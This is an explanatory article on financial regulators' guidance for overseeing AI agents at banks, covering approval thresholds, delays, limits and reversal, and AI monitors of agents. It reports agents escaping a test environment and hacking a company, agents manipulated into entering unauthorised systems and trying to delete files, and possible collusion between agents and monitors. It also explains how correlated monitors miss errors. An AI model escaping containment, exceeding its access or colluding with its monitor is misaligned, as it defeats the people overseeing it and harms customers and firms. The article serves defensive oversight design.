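In June the Financial Stability Board accepted that people can't monitor AI agents' decisions in real time as use of the agents grows. It listed the assumption that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions about AI. It also warned that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to correct. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that firms were already using agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

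Most of the Board's suggestions would have people set limits on AI agents rather than review each decision. Besides requiring approval for large payments, a bank could prohibit some actions, give each agent only the access its task needs, and keep agents out of payment systems so that a person has to make the transfer. The Board added that AI might have to do some of the monitoring, but that firms and individuals would remain accountable for the result.

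The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists about 120 responses to this draft, from individuals and from companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Visa. The Board published its final guidance on 15 October. CNA reported that the Board had strengthened its advice on agents because of this feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks. The additions include the calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear approval triggers.

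This position is compatible with the draft's doubts about human review, because a bank can have people examine fewer actions, but much more closely. The guidance leaves the bank to decide which ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the guidance as a toolkit that firms can adapt to their own risks and that the Board will update as necessary.

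The final version drops the advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warns instead that they do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for the design of a veto because a manager who tells a new clerk to clear the backlog of alerts can assume the clerk won't simply close them all, but has to rule that out explicitly with an agent. A confused clerk also tends to make a few mistakes before somebody notices, whereas a thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake within a minute.

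### Flexibility and accountability

The GFMA (2026), which represents three regional associations of banks and other financial firms, asked the Board not to imply that every use of AI needs human oversight. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls, alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models may work better than manual steps that add nothing. The evidence on reviewers supports part of this, because a reviewer with one minute per file costs money and catches few errors.

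The GFMA's argument has a weak point, which is who decides that a use is low-risk. The GFMA would also let business departments test and monitor low-risk uses without involving the separate risk function. To save money, a department could classify an agent that closes money-laundering alerts as an internal productivity tool, and nobody independent would check the agent's work. A bank that accepts the GFMA's argument should therefore have its risk staff approve the classification.

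JPMorgan Chase's response was similar but more specific about where people should stay involved. It accepted that human review has practical limits with agents, especially several working together, but still called it an important safeguard for irreversible or high-impact actions. In its scheme, when an agent must stop and ask depends on an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effect on outsiders. The bank describes controls it is still building for more advanced agents, so its response isn't evidence that they work.

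In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, recommended related controls for trading that don't require anyone to approve a trade. He argued that firms should extensively train deep-learning trading algorithms, test them in simulated markets alongside other algorithms, and constrain them with tight risk and stop-loss limits.

JPMorgan Chase and the Board both want a human to remain accountable, which raises the problem of the moral crumple zone again. The named owner of an agent that closes 12,000 alerts a day can fairly answer for the agent's access, its limits and the tests it had to pass, but not for each closure. JPMorgan Chase proposes recording who authorised each material action and under what authority, which would help a bank find the person who made the relevant choice.

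Internal accountability does little for a customer whose money has gone to the wrong place. Foveal Risk Advisory criticised the draft for treating oversight of agents as an internal matter, even though an agent's actions can also affect a consumer's payment rights. A bank's limit might keep its own losses small but still leave a customer unable to pay rent, so the bank's plan for a faulty agent has to include repaying customers quickly.

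### AI that watches AI

A monitoring AI can solve much of the capacity problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, of which 50 are wrong. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 278 full-time staff. If a monitoring AI caught 90% of the errors and raised a false alarm on 2% of the correct payments, seven staff could review the resulting 244 alarms, but five wrong payments would get through.

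That result assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If both use the same underlying model, they may misread the same unusual invoice in the same way. If this makes the monitor miss half of the agent's errors outright, it catches only 22 or 23 wrong payments, and about 27 get through. The number of alarms falls only from 244 to about 222, so the people who read them are unlikely to notice the change.

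The bank can detect this fault with Shankar S's test of independence, which applies to any trigger for human review. A monitor is a weak check if it uses the agent's model and reads the agent's account of what it did. The bank can improve the monitor by using a model from another developer and giving the monitor the original invoice. A simple program that compares each payment with the purchase order may be better still, because it can't misread the invoice the way a language model does. Even the flawed monitor catches 45% of the errors, slightly more than the good human reviewers in the loan example. It makes sense to compare a monitor with what people would actually catch in the time they have.

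The June draft warned that agents might collude. This risk is a good reason not to let an agent and its monitor exchange messages. An agent may also get past the controls around it. CNA cited a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Better Markets warned that practices each firm applies to itself can't catch risks that appear only when many firms act together. Even an independent monitor would miss these risks. Ten banks might each program their trading agents to stop when prices fall by 5%. Each rule protects the bank that sets it, but if all ten stop at once, sellers may find no buyers and prices may fall further. Only a supervisor who can see all ten rules could object to their combined effect.

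### Four ways to keep control of a fast agent

A bank can require approval before an AI agent takes large actions, delay actions so that someone can cancel them, limit what the agent can do, or review its work afterwards and reverse mistakes.

| Control | When people act | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above a value | Before each large action | Large, infrequent payments and loans | Small errors can add up |
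| Delayed execution | During the waiting period | Batches in which errors form a pattern | Useless if nobody looks, and impossible for some payments |
| Limits set in advance | Before the agent starts, and when it reaches a limit | Fast, repetitive work such as trading | Errors within the limits go through |
| Review and reversal | After the action | Cheap actions that the bank can undo | The money may be gone |

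Suppose the agent's 10,000 daily payments total $20 million. Only 200 exceed $10,000, but they account for $12 million, or 60% of the money. Six people can approve all 200 at ten minutes each. If a fault then makes the agent pay each of the other 9,800 invoices twice, the bank sends out an extra $8 million without anyone having to approve it, because none of those payments exceeds $10,000.

Reviewers can also miss errors in payments large enough to require their approval. In August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. All three people who approved the transaction had misunderstood the software's settings. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won its case on appeal two years later.

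If the bank held small payments for two hours, a simple program could find the duplicate invoices before the money left. The delay gives people time but adds no reviewers, so it works mainly when software can flag suspicious cases for them. The delay is also a veto in the strict sense.

The law also limits how long banks can delay payments. European banks have to complete an instant euro transfer within ten seconds of receiving the order, which leaves no time for human review. Britain lets banks hold some payments for up to four business days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Banks have more freedom to delay their own payments, such as those to suppliers.

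Payment limits would stop the duplicates without anyone having to spot them, and an hourly limit would do so sooner than a daily one. The small payments normally total $8 million over an eight-hour day. With a daily limit of $9 million, the faulty agent would stop only after sending $4.5 million in duplicates. With an hourly limit of $1.2 million, it would stop after 36 minutes and $600,000 in duplicates. A person would then decide whether to restart it.

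In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when faulty trading software, which was not AI, sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no adequate control to block orders once the firm's total exposure passed a set level. Before trading began, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers that were working properly, which made it worse. A manual kill switch would have helped only if staff had quickly realized they needed to use it.

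A limit also has to be outside the agent's control. DIGIT reported a case from the Board's final guidance in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Instructing such an agent not to delete files would be a weak safeguard, because the same manipulation might make it ignore the instruction. If the agent's account has no permission to delete files, the agent can't use that account to delete them, even when manipulated.

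A limit can make matters worse if it stops an agent halfway through a task. An agent that has taken $5,000 from one account but not yet credited another should finish the transfer or return the money. JPMorgan Chase therefore recommends that, where appropriate, agents be able to go back to a known safe state or hand the task to a person. It also warns about repeated attempts that compound an error, as when an agent resends a payment because the first confirmation was slow.

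### What a bank can take back

Review after the event is the cheapest of the four controls, but it depends on being able to reverse the action. The rules on reversal vary by country and contract, and many actions are only partly reversible.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a payment | Yes, by releasing it | A missed wage or rent payment |
| Refusing a loan | Usually, by reconsidering | The customer may have lost the purchase |
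| Closing an alert | Yes, by reopening it | The suspicious money may have left |
| US batch payment | Within five banking days, for errors such as duplicates | The recipient may have spent the money |
| Wire or instant payment | Normally only if the recipient agrees or a court orders it | A long dispute |
| Exchange trade | Rarely, if the price was clearly wrong | Otherwise, the cost of an opposite trade |
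| Signed loan | No, except as the contract or law allows | The whole credit risk |
| Sending out confidential data | No | The recipient may keep or copy it |

Knight's trades show that the exception for exchanges is narrow. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

The payment value above which an agent needs approval should therefore depend on the payment method. Suppose 0.5% of payments are wrong, reviewers catch 40% of those, and each review costs $25. If the bank can never recover a wrong payment, a review saves an average of 0.2% of the payment's value, so reviews are worth their cost for payments above $12,500. If the bank normally recovers 90% of the money, a review saves only a tenth as much, and the threshold rises to $125,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of wrongly stopping good payments, which would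 raise both thresholds. A bank that uses a single threshold for wires and batch payments will review too few wires or too many batch payments.

Because holds are easier to reverse than payments, it may also make sense to give an agent more freedom to hold payments than to release them, as long as people review the holds quickly. A bank can lift a mistaken freeze on an account in seconds, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment because of it.
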